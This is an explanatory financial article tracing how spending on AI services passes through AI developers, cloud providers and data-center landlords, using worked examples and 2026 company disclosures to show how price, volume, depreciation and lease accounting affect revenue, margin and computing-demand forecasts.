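# How AI Compute Demand Becomes Data-Center Rent, Revenue and Margin

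## Who pays whom for AI computing

Training and running AI models takes a lot of computing, and several leading developers rent it rather than own it. Part of what people and businesses pay for AI services therefore goes to the cloud companies that supply the chips. Those companies in turn pay chip makers, electricity suppliers and, often, the owners of the buildings that house the chips. Each payment falls under a contract with its own unit, length and exit terms, so a change in AI use affects each company at a different time and by a different amount. Forecasting a data-center owner's rent or a cloud company's profit from AI demand requires tracing that demand through each contract.

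### What each company sells

AI users, the people and businesses that pay for AI services, buy from AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train models and sell access to them. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes two main ways of charging. A business that sends requests to a model from its own software pays per million tokens, where a token is roughly a word of text. A person or an office that uses a finished product such as ChatGPT pays a monthly or annual subscription for each user.

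Neither arrangement commits the user for long. About $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses paying by use, and many of its contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). The company has been trying to move business customers to multi-year deals with a minimum spend by offering cheaper tokens. At the end of June it had a backlog of about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue not yet earned, while its own commitments to buy cloud computing came to at least $475 billion.

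Those commitments are to cloud providers, which sell computing as a service. The largest, called hyperscalers, are Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and Meta, though Meta uses its data centers mainly for its own products. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale, are smaller specialists that mostly rent out AI chips. The chips are usually graphics processing units (GPUs), and the basic unit of sale is the GPU-hour, the use of one chip for one hour. Small customers pay by the hour for what they use, with extra charges for storage and network traffic. Large customers sign compute contracts that reserve a block of chips for months or years. Analysts often restate the price of such a block in dollars per megawatt per year, because the power the chips draw is a convenient measure of the block's size.

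Many large compute contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the buyer owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. By Sean's (2026) count in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, Anthropic must pay Google a minimum of $121.3 billion under such terms, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. The Microsoft and Google agreements run to 2033 and Amazon's to 2036, and Anthropic can end them only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). Anthropic also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, the AI business of SpaceX, under terms that run into 2029. SpaceXAI can count on far less of that sum, because either side can leave on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027.

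Landlords own data centers and lease space, power and cooling to cloud providers. Some build for a single tenant, while a colocation provider may serve many in one building. A lease sets a monthly price per kilowatt of capacity, and leases to neoclouds typically run 10 to 15 years. Chip and server makers sell their equipment outright, and power companies charge by the kilowatt-hour.

| Seller | Main buyer | Product | Unit | Rough length of commitment |
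|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | AI users | Access to models | Million tokens, or one user per month | None to a year; longer for some businesses |
| Cloud provider | AI developers, other cloud providers | Use of chips | GPU-hour or megawatt-year | An hour to ten years |
| Landlord | Cloud providers | Space, power and cooling | Kilowatt per month | Often 10 to 15 years |
| Chip and server makers | Cloud providers | Equipment | Server or rack | Single purchase |
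| Power company | Landlords or cloud providers | Electricity | Kilowatt-hour | Metered use |

Commitments tend to get longer as payments pass from customers to neoclouds to landlords. Measured AI's *Neoclouds* (2026) estimates that a GPU earns a premium price for two to five years, while leases on the buildings run 10 to 15 years. A neocloud with a five-year customer contract and a 15-year lease has to find new customers for its space, or new chips to put in it, at least once before the lease ends.

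Some suppliers also finance the AI developers that buy from them. Google and Amazon sell computing to Anthropic, own shares in it and have offered it further conditional financing of up to $20 billion and $15 billion respectively. Broadcom, a chip company, leases equipment to Anthropic and finances the rent on it. A supplier's sales to a developer and its investment in that developer can therefore rise or fall together.

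### One company in four roles

A hyperscaler can occupy several places in the chain at once. Microsoft sells computing through its cloud business, Azure, which took in $33.2 billion in the September 2026 quarter, up 48% from a year earlier (Bishop 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*). It also builds and owns data centers, including the Fairwater campus in Wisconsin. Its capital spending that quarter was $45.2 billion.

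Microsoft is also a large tenant, and in its annual report for the year to June 2026 it disclosed $329.1 billion of leases, mostly for data centers, that had not yet started. That was up from $92.7 billion a year earlier, according to BTW Media, which cautions against reading the figure as debt, cash already spent or working capacity, because the leases start at various dates up to fiscal 2033 and some still depend on conditions. Finance leases already running, which accountants treat much like purchases, had an average of 13 years left.

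The fourth role is the neocloud's customer. At a site in Ward County, Texas, that customer is Microsoft. The landlord, Ionic Digital, mined bitcoin there until late 2025. In October 2025 it leased the site to the neocloud Nscale for 10.5 years, at a base rent of $65 per kilowatt per month on an original 234 megawatts (MW), or about $183 million a year. Nscale announced that it would install about 104,000 NVIDIA GPUs and supply computing from them to Microsoft in stages from the third quarter of 2026. Microsoft pays Nscale, and Nscale pays Ionic, although Measured AI reports that Microsoft may take over the lease if Nscale becomes insolvent. NVIDIA guaranteed Nscale's rent for the first five years, up to $860.3 million.

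Microsoft can then sell such capacity to its own customers, as Christian (2026) describes in *The Hyperscaler AI Arms Race*. When it does, the same computing produces revenue for Microsoft, Nscale and Ionic, so adding up the three figures counts some of the money three times.

Microsoft declined an optional 700 MW at Nscale's Texas campus but kept its existing agreement there, according to *Microsoft Passed on Nscale's Texas AI Expansion Option, Reuters Reports* (EconoTimes, November 2026). Revenue forecasts should exclude optional capacity like this until the customer commits to it.

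### Why leasing grew beside self-building

Hyperscalers used to build and own most of their data centers. In *Data Centers* (2026), Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, lists speed and power among the reasons for the shift toward renting. The two are closely related because a new grid connection takes about four years on average. A landlord who already has one, as many former bitcoin miners do, can offer a building sooner than a hyperscaler could build one on bare land. Christian estimates that building a large hyperscale data center from scratch takes two to four years.

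Companies also lease to conserve capital. In Van Nieuwerburgh's example, a 200 MW site for AI training costs $8.2 billion: $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for the computing equipment. A company that leases the building doesn't have to pay to build it and has more cash left for chips. If the company also rents the chips from a neocloud, the neocloud owns the equipment when demand weakens.

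In October 2025 Meta sold 80% of Hyperion, its data center project in Louisiana, to the investment firm Blue Owl and arranged to rent it back under five consecutive four-year leases. Meta mainly gained the option to stop renting at the end of each lease. The bonds that finance the project yield 1.2 percentage points more than Meta's own debt, which Van Nieuwerburgh estimates will add $5.7 billion in interest. Meta also guaranteed the investors a minimum value for the property if it leaves early, so it kept part of an owner's risk.

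### The accounting terms

Revenue is what a company earns from its customers in a period, before any costs. Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of providing the service. Gross margin is gross profit as a percentage of revenue. Operating profit is gross profit minus the costs of running the wider business, such as sales, research and administration. Net profit is what remains after interest, tax and any other gains or losses. Landlords more often report net operating income (NOI), which is a property's revenue minus the cost of running it, before interest and depreciation.

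Microsoft's Intelligent Cloud division, which includes Azure, had revenue of $137.8 billion in the year to June 2026 and direct costs of $57.9 billion. That left a gross profit of $79.9 billion, a gross margin of 58%. After another $22.9 billion of operating expenses, operating profit was $57.0 billion. Microsoft reports tax only for the company as a whole, which made $155.2 billion in operating profit and $133.7 billion in net profit. The division also sells software that customers run on their own machines, so 58% is not the margin on renting out AI chips.

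Depreciation, which spreads the cost of a long-lived asset over the years of its use, makes NOI and gross profit hard to compare. A cloud provider's gross profit subtracts depreciation on its chips, but a landlord's NOI does not subtract depreciation on the building. A landlord's NOI, as a share of revenue, can therefore be much higher than its tenant's gross margin without the landlord being the more profitable business.

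### The example site

The following site and the two companies that run it are invented. The example uses round numbers to make the arithmetic easy to follow, with real contracts alongside as a check.

A cloud provider leases a data center with 100 MW of power for servers, not counting power for cooling. It installs about 50,000 GPUs, which cost $3.6 billion including their servers and network. Customers rent all the GPUs for every hour of the year, paying an average of about $2.74 for each of the 438 million GPU-hours.

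| Cloud provider, per year | $ million | Landlord, per year | $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,200 | Rent | 180 |
| Rent | −180 | Reimbursed power | 60 |
| Power | −60 | Power | −60 |
| Other running costs | −60 | Operations | −20 |
| Depreciation | −600 | | |
| Gross profit | 300 | NOI | 160 |
| Gross margin | 25% | | |

The provider pays $180 million in rent, which is the landlord's rental income and equals $150 per kilowatt per month. The landlord also buys the electricity and bills the provider for it at cost. This reimbursed power raises the landlord's revenue to $240 million but adds nothing to its NOI.

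Depreciation is the largest cost, at half of the provider's revenue. It is based on an assumed equipment life of six years, and a shorter life would raise the yearly charge. Rent takes 15 cents of each dollar of revenue. The accounts stop at gross profit, before the costs of sales staff, head office, interest and tax. A provider that borrowed the full $3.6 billion at 7% would owe about $250 million in interest in the first year, most of its gross profit.

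The real prices closest to those in the example come mostly from company disclosures. The example's revenue of $12 million per MW is within the range of $9.7 million to $18.7 million a year that *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates for contracts of five years or more. Microsoft's contract with the neocloud IREN is at the bottom of that range. The example's equipment costs $36 million per MW, which is more than the $29 million per MW that IREN paid for its GPU servers and less than Van Nieuwerburgh's $40 million for a full set of computing equipment.

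The number of chips is somewhat high. For comparison, a site in Denton, Texas, that CoreWeave rents had more than 50,000 GPUs on roughly 130 MW in March 2026. The power bill is low but not implausible. If the site draws 1.4 MW from the grid for each MW that reaches the servers, $60 million works out to about five cents per kilowatt-hour, close to the price in Ward County.

The example's rent of $150 per kilowatt of computing power per month is harder to compare with actual leases. Nscale pays about $157 at a site in North Carolina but the equivalent of only about $90 at Ward County, largely because it bears the construction cost there. The example's landlord pays for its own building. Building 100 MW would cost $1.1 billion at Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of $11 million per MW, or $1.6 billion at $16 million per MW, the top of IREN's range. The landlord's annual NOI of $160 million would then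 be between 10% and about 15% of the construction cost, before it pays its lenders.

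## How to tell pressure on revenue, margin and gross profit apart

Analysts use the word "pressure" for three different changes in a cloud provider's accounts. Revenue pressure means that customers pay the company fewer dollars. Margin pressure means that direct costs take a larger share of each dollar. Gross-profit pressure means that fewer dollars remain after those costs. Two formulas connect them:

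gross profit = revenue × gross margin

revenue = price × paid volume

At the example site, $1,200 million of revenue at a 25% margin gives $300 million of gross profit. A falling margin does not always reduce gross profit. If revenue doubles, gross profit shrinks only if the margin falls by more than half.

When revenue, margin or gross profit changes, an analyst can check the possible causes in this order: price, paid volume, cost mix, accounting classification, then capital employed. Price and paid volume come first because together they account for any change in revenue. Costs account for the rest of the change in gross profit. Accounting choices can change a margin even when the business hasn't changed, so the analyst needs to check them before comparing companies. Capital comes last because a return on capital is only as reliable as the profit figure used to calculate it.

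### Price and paid volume

Suppose the price at the example site falls 10%, to about $2.47 per GPU-hour (case A). The provider owes the same rent and has the same equipment, so its costs stay at $900 million. Revenue falls to $1,080 million, and gross profit falls 40%, to $180 million. When costs are fixed, the percentage fall in gross profit equals the percentage price cut divided by the original gross margin, here 10% divided by 25%. A provider with a 50% margin would lose 20% of its gross profit from the same cut.

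In case B the provider keeps its first site at the original price and opens a second, identical one at a price 10% lower. In case C it also has two sites, but the price at both is 20% below the original.

| Case | Revenue, $ million | Gross profit, $ million | Gross margin | Gross profit per $100 of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original site | 1,200 | 300 | 25% | $8.3 |
| A: one site, 10% cheaper | 1,080 | 180 | 16.7% | $5.0 |
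| B: second site added, 10% cheaper | 2,280 | 480 | 21.1% | $6.7 |
| C: two sites, both 20% cheaper | 1,920 | 120 | 6.25% | $1.7 |

Compared with the original site, case B has margin pressure but no pressure on revenue or gross profit. In case C, revenue is up 60% but gross profit is down 60%. Splitting the change in gross profit into volume and price effects explains the difference. In both cases, the second site would add $300 million of gross profit at the old price, but the lower price removes $120 million in case B and $480 million in case C.

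The main difference between B and C is whether the lower price applies to the first site, which depends on contracts. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* separates committed contracts, whose revenue the company records "ratably over the contract period", from on-demand sales, which it bills monthly by use. A fall in market prices affects on-demand revenue almost at once, but affects committed revenue only when a contract ends or is renegotiated. A provider with long contracts on its existing sites is therefore closer to case B while those contracts last.

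Price and volume can be hard to separate from the accounts alone. If prices at both sites fell by 12.5%, revenue would be $2,100 million, gross profit $300 million and the margin 14.3%. All three figures would be the same if prices held but customers at the second site started paying three months late while the provider bore a full year of the site's costs. The following year, with the second site full, gross profit would rise to $600 million after the delay but stay at $300 million after the price cut.

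CoreWeave's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $2,575 million, up 112% from a year earlier, according to its *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand* (2026). Its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out share-based pay and some acquisition costs, fell from 16% to 5%. Fortune's *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites sold out capacity* (2026) reported that Intrator told investors prices for access to NVIDIA's newest chips were "setting new highs", which suggests that falling prices did not cause the drop in margin.

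Revenue per megawatt would have misled an analyst about CoreWeave's prices. CoreWeave (2025) reported revenue of $1,365 million for the third quarter of 2025. Its active power averaged about 530 MW that quarter, taking the midpoint of the start and end values, so annualized revenue was about $10.3 million per MW. The same calculation for the second quarter of 2026 gives about $8.2 million, a fifth lower, while the company was reporting record prices.

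New sites are a likelier explanation than discounts. CoreWeave added nearly 500 MW in that quarter alone, and power that comes on near the end of a quarter adds little to that quarter's revenue. The finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, had forecast that margins would start 2026 in low single digits and return to low double digits by the fourth quarter "as deployed capacity matures" (Constellation Research, *CoreWeave tops $5 billion in revenue for 2025*). The adjusted margin reached double digits in the third quarter (24/7 Wall St., *CoreWeave hits double-digit margins a quarter ahead of schedule*, 2026). Such a quick recovery fits a delay in revenue from new sites better than a lasting price cut. However, the second-quarter release gives no average price or count of paid hours, so this explanation rests partly on managers' statements.

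A fall in paid hours reduces gross profit nearly as much as the same percentage fall in price. If customers paid for 10% fewer hours at the example site, revenue would again be $1,080 million. The provider would save at most about $6 million of electricity on idle chips, so gross profit could reach about $186 million instead of $180 million.

### Cost mix and reimbursed power

If price and volume don't explain a change in margin, the next thing to check is the cost of each input. Electricity is the hard one to interpret, because the contract determines which company bears the cost and whether reimbursement for it counts as revenue.

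In case D the landlord's power bill doubles, from $60 million to $120 million, and the tenant reimburses all of it. The landlord's revenue rises by a quarter.

| Landlord, $ million | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | 180 | 180 |
| Reimbursed power | 60 | 120 |
| Revenue | 240 | 300 |
| Power and operations | −80 | −140 |
| NOI | 160 | 160 |
| NOI margin | 66.7% | 53.3% |

The reimbursed power has changed the landlord's revenue and margin but not its NOI. Leaving reimbursed power out of both revenue and costs gives a margin of 88.9% before and after. A landlord whose tenant pays the power company directly would report 88.9%, so two identical buildings can have NOI margins more than 20 points apart. A fall in electricity prices also raises the reported margin of a landlord that is reimbursed for power, even if its business hasn't improved.

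If the landlord had instead agreed to a fixed price that included electricity, revenue would stay at $240 million and NOI would fall to $100 million, a real loss of income. An analyst therefore has to find out whether the lease bills power at cost before interpreting a landlord's margin.

With reimbursed power, the cloud provider pays the whole increase. If it can't raise its own prices, revenue stays at $1,200 million, gross profit falls from $300 million to $240 million, and the margin falls to 20%. If its customer contracts let it bill the extra $60 million, revenue rises to $1,260 million and gross profit stays at $300 million, so only the margin is under pressure, falling to 23.8%.

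Companies often report which costs are growing fastest. CoreWeave's cost of revenue rose by $960 million in 2025, going from 26% to 28% of revenue. The annual report attributes about $566 million of the increase to rent and $203 million to utilities, so most of it came from the cost of occupying new buildings. The company also warns that this percentage may change depending on when data centers go live, so an increase in rent as a share of revenue doesn't prove that rent per kilowatt has gone up.

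### What each company counts as a cost

Gross margin depends on which costs a company includes in cost of revenue. CoreWeave includes only the smaller part of its equipment depreciation there and records the rest on another line.

| Cost | Line in CoreWeave's accounts | Wording in the annual report |
|---|---|---|
| Rent and electricity | Cost of revenue | "rent, utilities including power" |
| Depreciation on power equipment | Cost of revenue | "depreciation of power installation and distribution systems" |
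| Depreciation on servers and network | Technology and infrastructure | "related to our servers, switches, networking equipment" |
| Interest on some leases | Interest expense | "interest associated with our finance leases" |

CoreWeave doesn't report gross profit. Subtracting its cost of revenue from its revenue gives a gross margin of 72% for 2025, but that cost excludes server depreciation. Excluding server depreciation in the same way raises the example site's margin from 25% to 75%, although the site, its customers and its cash are the same. It also makes the effect of a price cut look much smaller. In case A, the margin before depreciation falls from 75% to 72.2%, while the margin after depreciation falls from 25% to 16.7%.

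Staff at the SEC, the US securities regulator, expect a company that leaves depreciation out of its cost of sales to say so in the line's name, with words such as "exclusive of depreciation shown separately below". In *Non-GAAP Financial Measures*, the staff also object to a company using the name "Gross Profit" for a figure it calculates differently from the accounting rules. This guidance helps a reader of the filings but doesn't help much with a ratio on a financial website, where the reader may not know which lines went into it.

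Many companies publish an "adjusted" version of earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA) that leaves out other costs too. Under SEC staff guidance reproduced by PwC, a company has to give such a figure a title that distinguishes it from plain EBITDA. The adjustments are large for a business that buys as many chips as CoreWeave. In the second quarter of 2026, it had an operating loss of $49 million. It added back $1,393 million of depreciation and amortization, $165 million of share-based pay and $1 million of acquisition costs, and reported adjusted EBITDA of $1,510 million. Its operating margin was −2% and its adjusted EBITDA margin was 59%.

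Adjusted EBITDA is useful for judging how much cash a site produces before the company pays lenders and replaces equipment. It is less useful for judging price because it excludes depreciation, which is the cost a provider most needs to recover when a GPU loses much of its value within a few years. CoreWeave's adjusted operating income subtracts depreciation but not interest, so the company could report a double-digit adjusted margin for the third quarter and still lose $709 million, as EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026) reported.

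Two companies that record depreciation on the same line can also report different amounts for the same equipment, because they spread its cost over different periods. The example provider spreads $3.6 billion of equipment over six years. Over five years, the annual charge would be $720 million instead of $600 million, and gross profit would be $180 million, the same as after a 10% price cut. Cash would not change. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that hyperscalers have lengthened their depreciation schedules, which raises their reported earnings, even as newer chips reduce the value of older ones. A margin that rises in the year of such a change needs recalculating on the old schedule.

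Lease accounting causes a similar problem. Accountants classify a lease as either an operating lease, whose cost appears as rent, or a finance lease, whose cost they split into amortization and interest. The interest is deducted after gross profit and operating profit. CoreWeave generally treats a lease as a finance lease if it lasts for more than 75% of the asset's useful life, or if the payments are worth at least 90% of the property's market value. If the example provider's 15-year lease were a finance lease at a 7% interest rate, annual amortization of about $109 million would replace the $180 million of rent. Gross margin would rise to about 31%, although the provider would pay the landlord the same amount. This difference matters when comparing Microsoft, which has long finance leases, with a neocloud that mostly has operating leases.

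Operating leases also create a timing difference between the rent a provider records and the rent it pays. CoreWeave's contracts contain "rent-free periods or escalating rent payment provisions", but US accounting rules generally spread the total evenly over the lease. If the example's $180 million is the average of a rent that rises 3% a year for 15 years, the provider would pay about $145 million in the first year and about $220 million in the last, but record $180 million every year. Gross profit would therefore understate the cash left after rent in the early years and overstate it in the later ones. The lease lines in CoreWeave's cash-flow statement suggest that in the second quarter of 2026 it recorded roughly $100 million more rent than it paid.

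Landlords also record rental income evenly over the lease. Digital Realty (2026), one of the largest colocation providers, announced first-quarter bookings worth $707 million of "annualized GAAP base rent" (GAAP is the US accounting rules). If a new tenant's rent starts low and rises, the cash it pays in the first year can be well below its annualized GAAP rent. Because partners own part of the buildings, Digital Realty's share of the bookings was $423 million, which is the figure to compare with its share of the costs.

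Property companies have their own profit measure, funds from operations (FFO), which broadly adds depreciation on buildings back to net income and removes gains from selling them. FFO can move in the opposite direction from net income. In the second quarter of 2026, net income at Digital Realty (2026) fell from $2.94 to $1.21 a share, while FFO rose from $1.75 to $2.73. An analyst would still need NOI to measure the profit from running the buildings.

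### Capital employed

In Case B, gross profit rose from $300 million to $480 million, but the provider doubled its equipment from $3.6 billion to $7.2 billion, so gross profit per dollar of equipment fell from 8.3% to 6.7%. The second site's gross profit was only 5% of the price of its equipment. Whether the site was worth building depends on the cost of financing it. At the 7% interest rate from the first section's example, the site's gross profit would not cover the interest on a loan for the full price of the equipment.

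The ratio should use the original cost of the equipment. After three years of depreciation, the first site's equipment would have a book value of $1.8 billion, and the same $300 million of gross profit would look like a return of 16.7%. A company that has stopped growing can therefore appear to be improving only because its equipment has depreciated. A company that is still building can look worse than it is, because its capital includes chips that have not yet earned a full year's revenue.

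Owning the building raises the margin much more than the return on capital. If the example provider had bought the data center for $1.2 billion and expected it to last 30 years, it would save the $180 million of rent but take on $20 million of building operating costs and $40 million of depreciation. Gross profit would rise to $420 million and the margin to 35%. But capital would also rise, to $4.8 billion, so gross profit would be 8.75% of capital, barely above the tenant's 8.3%. Most of the ten-point difference in margin is the owner's return on the money tied up in the building.

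A fair comparison therefore includes leased buildings as well as owned ones. At the end of June 2026, CoreWeave had $46.7 billion of property and equipment and another $16.6 billion of rights to use property under operating leases. Leaving out the leases would understate the capital in the business by about a quarter. The combined total still excludes leases that CoreWeave has signed but that have not started.

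Some obligations don't appear on the balance sheet until late. Van Nieuwerburgh gives the example of Meta's Hyperion campus. Accounting rules let Meta leave out every lease after the first because renewal isn't likely enough, and its guarantee to the investors because a payment isn't probable. Yet Meta will either renew or leave, and leaving triggers the guarantee. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that hyperscalers value this treatment partly because it keeps their reported return on invested capital high. To compare Meta with a company that owns its buildings, an analyst would have to add an estimate of the later lease payments, or of the guarantee, to Meta's capital.

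## How to turn AI developers' sales into a forecast of computing demand

A cloud provider's paid volume depends on how much computing its customers need, and AI developers are among its largest customers. Developers' sales are easier to find than their computing needs, but sales don't convert into computing at a fixed rate. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier. Kahn reported that its direct cost of serving customers rose only 135%, to $2.4 billion. A forecast that assumed serving costs would grow as fast as revenue would have been about six times the actual cost.

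### Serving customers and training models

Serving, or inference, means running a finished model to answer users' requests, and it grows with use. Developers also need computing to train new models and run experiments, but their spending on that depends more on their cash, their investors and their rivals' plans than on current sales. An analyst therefore has to forecast serving and training separately.

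Anthropic's accounts show roughly how much of its computing expense goes to serving customers. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expense at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and $9.9 billion for the third quarter, which leaves $8.9 billion for the first half. The $2.4 billion cost of serving customers was therefore at most about 27% of the first-half total. Most of the rest presumably went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. Kahn also gives $9.7 billion for research computing, but that is more than the entire first-half computing expense, so it probably includes salaries and other research costs.

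The split between training and serving changes from year to year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI spending, used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on serving in 2025, which puts serving at about 40% of the total. The two estimates may separate training from serving differently, but serving was the smaller part in both. At the 27% share, a 40% rise in serving would raise Anthropic's total computing by only about 11% if training stayed the same.

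For training, the simplest forecast starts from the budget:

training GPU-hours = training budget ÷ price per GPU-hour

If the price of a GPU-hour rises 10% and a developer's budget doesn't change, it can buy about 9% fewer hours. A developer can keep training through a period of weak sales if it has enough money. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

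### From tokens to GPU-hours

For serving, the forecast starts from use:

GPU-hours = tokens sold ÷ tokens produced per GPU-hour

Suppose an AI developer rents every GPU at the example site for a year. It pays the cloud provider $1,200 million for 438 million GPU-hours and uses all of them to serve customers. It sells 600 trillion tokens at an average of $4 per million, so its revenue is $2,400 million and each GPU-hour produces about 1.37 million tokens. The $4 price is arbitrary. At the same revenue, a lower price would mean more tokens per GPU-hour, but the percentages below would be the same.

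The number of tokens a GPU processes per hour varies widely between models. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), Zhuang, Qiao, Liu and colleagues ran the same 2,993 medical requests through nine models on two A800s, an older NVIDIA chip. The run times and token counts imply between 1.1 million and 13.7 million tokens per GPU-hour, counting both input and output.

Output per chip also depends on the load. When the researchers raised the number of simultaneous requests to one model from 8 to 128, output rose from about 2.2 million to 8.1 million tokens per GPU-hour, but each user received text at 7 tokens a second instead of 31. A developer that promises fast answers therefore needs more chips for the same number of tokens.

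Newer models can also use more tokens for the same work. One model in the test, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, produced ten times as many output tokens as an earlier model from the same team and took more than nine times as long to finish the same requests. A forecast based on the number of users would miss this increase.

Three adjustments bring the formula closer to a real developer's bill.

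- **Idle time.** A developer pays for enough chips to cover its busiest hours. If a chip produces 2 million tokens in a busy hour but is busy only 70% of the time, it produces 1.4 million per paid hour. Some growth in use can then fill idle hours before the developer has to rent more chips.
- **Tokens that no one buys individually.** Subscribers pay the same fee whether they use a little or a lot, up to their plan's limits. Subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reported. OpenAI also serves people who pay nothing and has shown them ads since February. The formula should count all the tokens a developer serves.
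- **Different chips.** Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and GPUs from both NVIDIA and AMD, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. One hour on each produces a different number of tokens, so the analyst has to convert them to a common unit, such as megawatts or hours on one reference chip.

### What a price cut does to computing demand

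Price elasticity measures how strongly customers respond to a change in price. With a constant elasticity, the new volume is:

new volume = old volume × (new price ÷ old price)^(−elasticity)

Suppose the developer cuts its price by 20%, to $3.20 per million tokens. The table gives the result for two invented elasticities. In the last row, better chips and software also reduce the GPU-hours needed per token by 30%.

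| After a 20% price cut | Elasticity 1.5 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens sold | +40% | +12% |
| Revenue, $ million (was 2,400) | 2,683 | 2,147 |
| GPU-hours needed, million (was 438) | 612 (+40%) | 490 (+12%) |
| The same, with 30% fewer hours per token | 428 (−2%) | 343 (−22%) |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the developer's revenue falls 11% while its need for computing rises 12%, so falling sales are poor evidence that a developer needs fewer chips. The price cut alone does not reduce computing demand, because customers buy at least as many tokens as before. Demand falls only if computing hours per token fall by enough to offset the extra tokens. In this example, that means a fall of more than 28% at the higher elasticity and more than 11% at the lower one.

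Developers often cut prices because serving has become cheaper. If hours per token fall 30% and the developer cuts its price by the same 30%, computing demand rises 20% with an elasticity of 1.5, stays the same with an elasticity of 1, and falls 16% with an elasticity of 0.5.

Customers who spend a fixed budget whatever the price have an elasticity of 1. If the price falls 20%, they buy 25% more tokens and the developer's revenue doesn't change. Some companies may now be close to an elasticity of 1. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described corporate "sticker shock" at AI bills, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called concern over costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far." This suggests customers care about price, but it doesn't measure their elasticity.

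The right elasticity also depends on whose demand the analyst is forecasting. When one developer cuts its price, some of the new volume comes from its rivals' customers, unless the rivals match the cut. A cloud provider that depends on one developer should use that developer's elasticity, but a forecast for the whole industry should use a lower figure that excludes switching.

### Prices, volumes and competition

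In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If customers kept using models of the same ability and computing hours per token fell at the same rate, token use would have to grow 13-fold a year to keep computing demand level. Many customers instead move to stronger models, which cost more per token, so the average price they pay falls more slowly.

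Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* tracks that average, weighting each model's price by how much people use it. The index fell from $0.79 per million tokens on November 14, 2026 to $0.65 on November 21. Silicon Data notes that the index can move when developers change prices, customers switch models, or models enter or leave the basket. For example, if a strong model costs $2 per million tokens and a cheap one $0.20, the average price falls from $0.80 to $0.65 when the strong model's share of tokens drops from a third to a quarter, even though neither model's price has changed. The cheap model probably also needs fewer GPU-hours per token, so applying the formula to each model separately is safer.

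Token volumes are harder to find than prices. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) complain in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing has no token volumes and no revenue or cost per token. They want the SEC to require such figures, as it already requires oil and gas producers to report output, average prices and unit costs.

An analyst without token counts can still remove the effect of price cuts from revenue growth. Anthropic reported that lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Without them, third-quarter revenue would have been about $17.6 billion rather than $17.0 billion. Growth from volume and changes in the mix of models was therefore about 52%, compared with reported growth of 47%, and the cuts lowered the average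 price by only about 3%. Because Anthropic was also releasing new models, the growth in volume doesn't show how customers responded to the lower prices.

Competition among developers affects both their prices and their market shares. OpenAI cut prices on its latest models to win more business customers, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (*OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*, 2026). Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) attributed Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth to a period when its models compared less well with its rivals', and expected growth to pick up again. If customers move from Anthropic to OpenAI, Anthropic's need for computing falls and OpenAI's rises. The total may hardly change, but different cloud companies may receive the money.

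Customers can also leave a developer by switching to an open-weight model, which is published for anyone to run. Based on results published by Zhuang and colleagues, running one such model, Qwen3-30B, cost about 13 cents per million tokens on chips the user owned and kept fully busy. At the cloud prices they quote for comparable chips, the same work would have cost between 45 and 90 cents. The model is small and the chips are old, so these figures are only a rough guide to today's prices. A customer who switches to such a model on rented chips reduces a developer's revenue but still needs GPU-hours.

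Developers' sales also leave out much of the market. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's research, training and serving together used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. Even with a good forecast for OpenAI and Anthropic, a forecast of total demand would need a separate estimate for companies such as Meta, which use chips in their own products.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's latest accounts

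Anthropic added third-quarter results to its filing on November 2, 2026. OpenAI's figures for the same quarter come from press reports on investor documents. Both companies' adjusted results leave out share-based pay, and Anthropic's also leave out charges for charitable donations.

| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion |
| Growth from the previous quarter | 47% | almost 50% |
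| Adjusted operating result | $2.5 billion profit | $10.9 billion loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |

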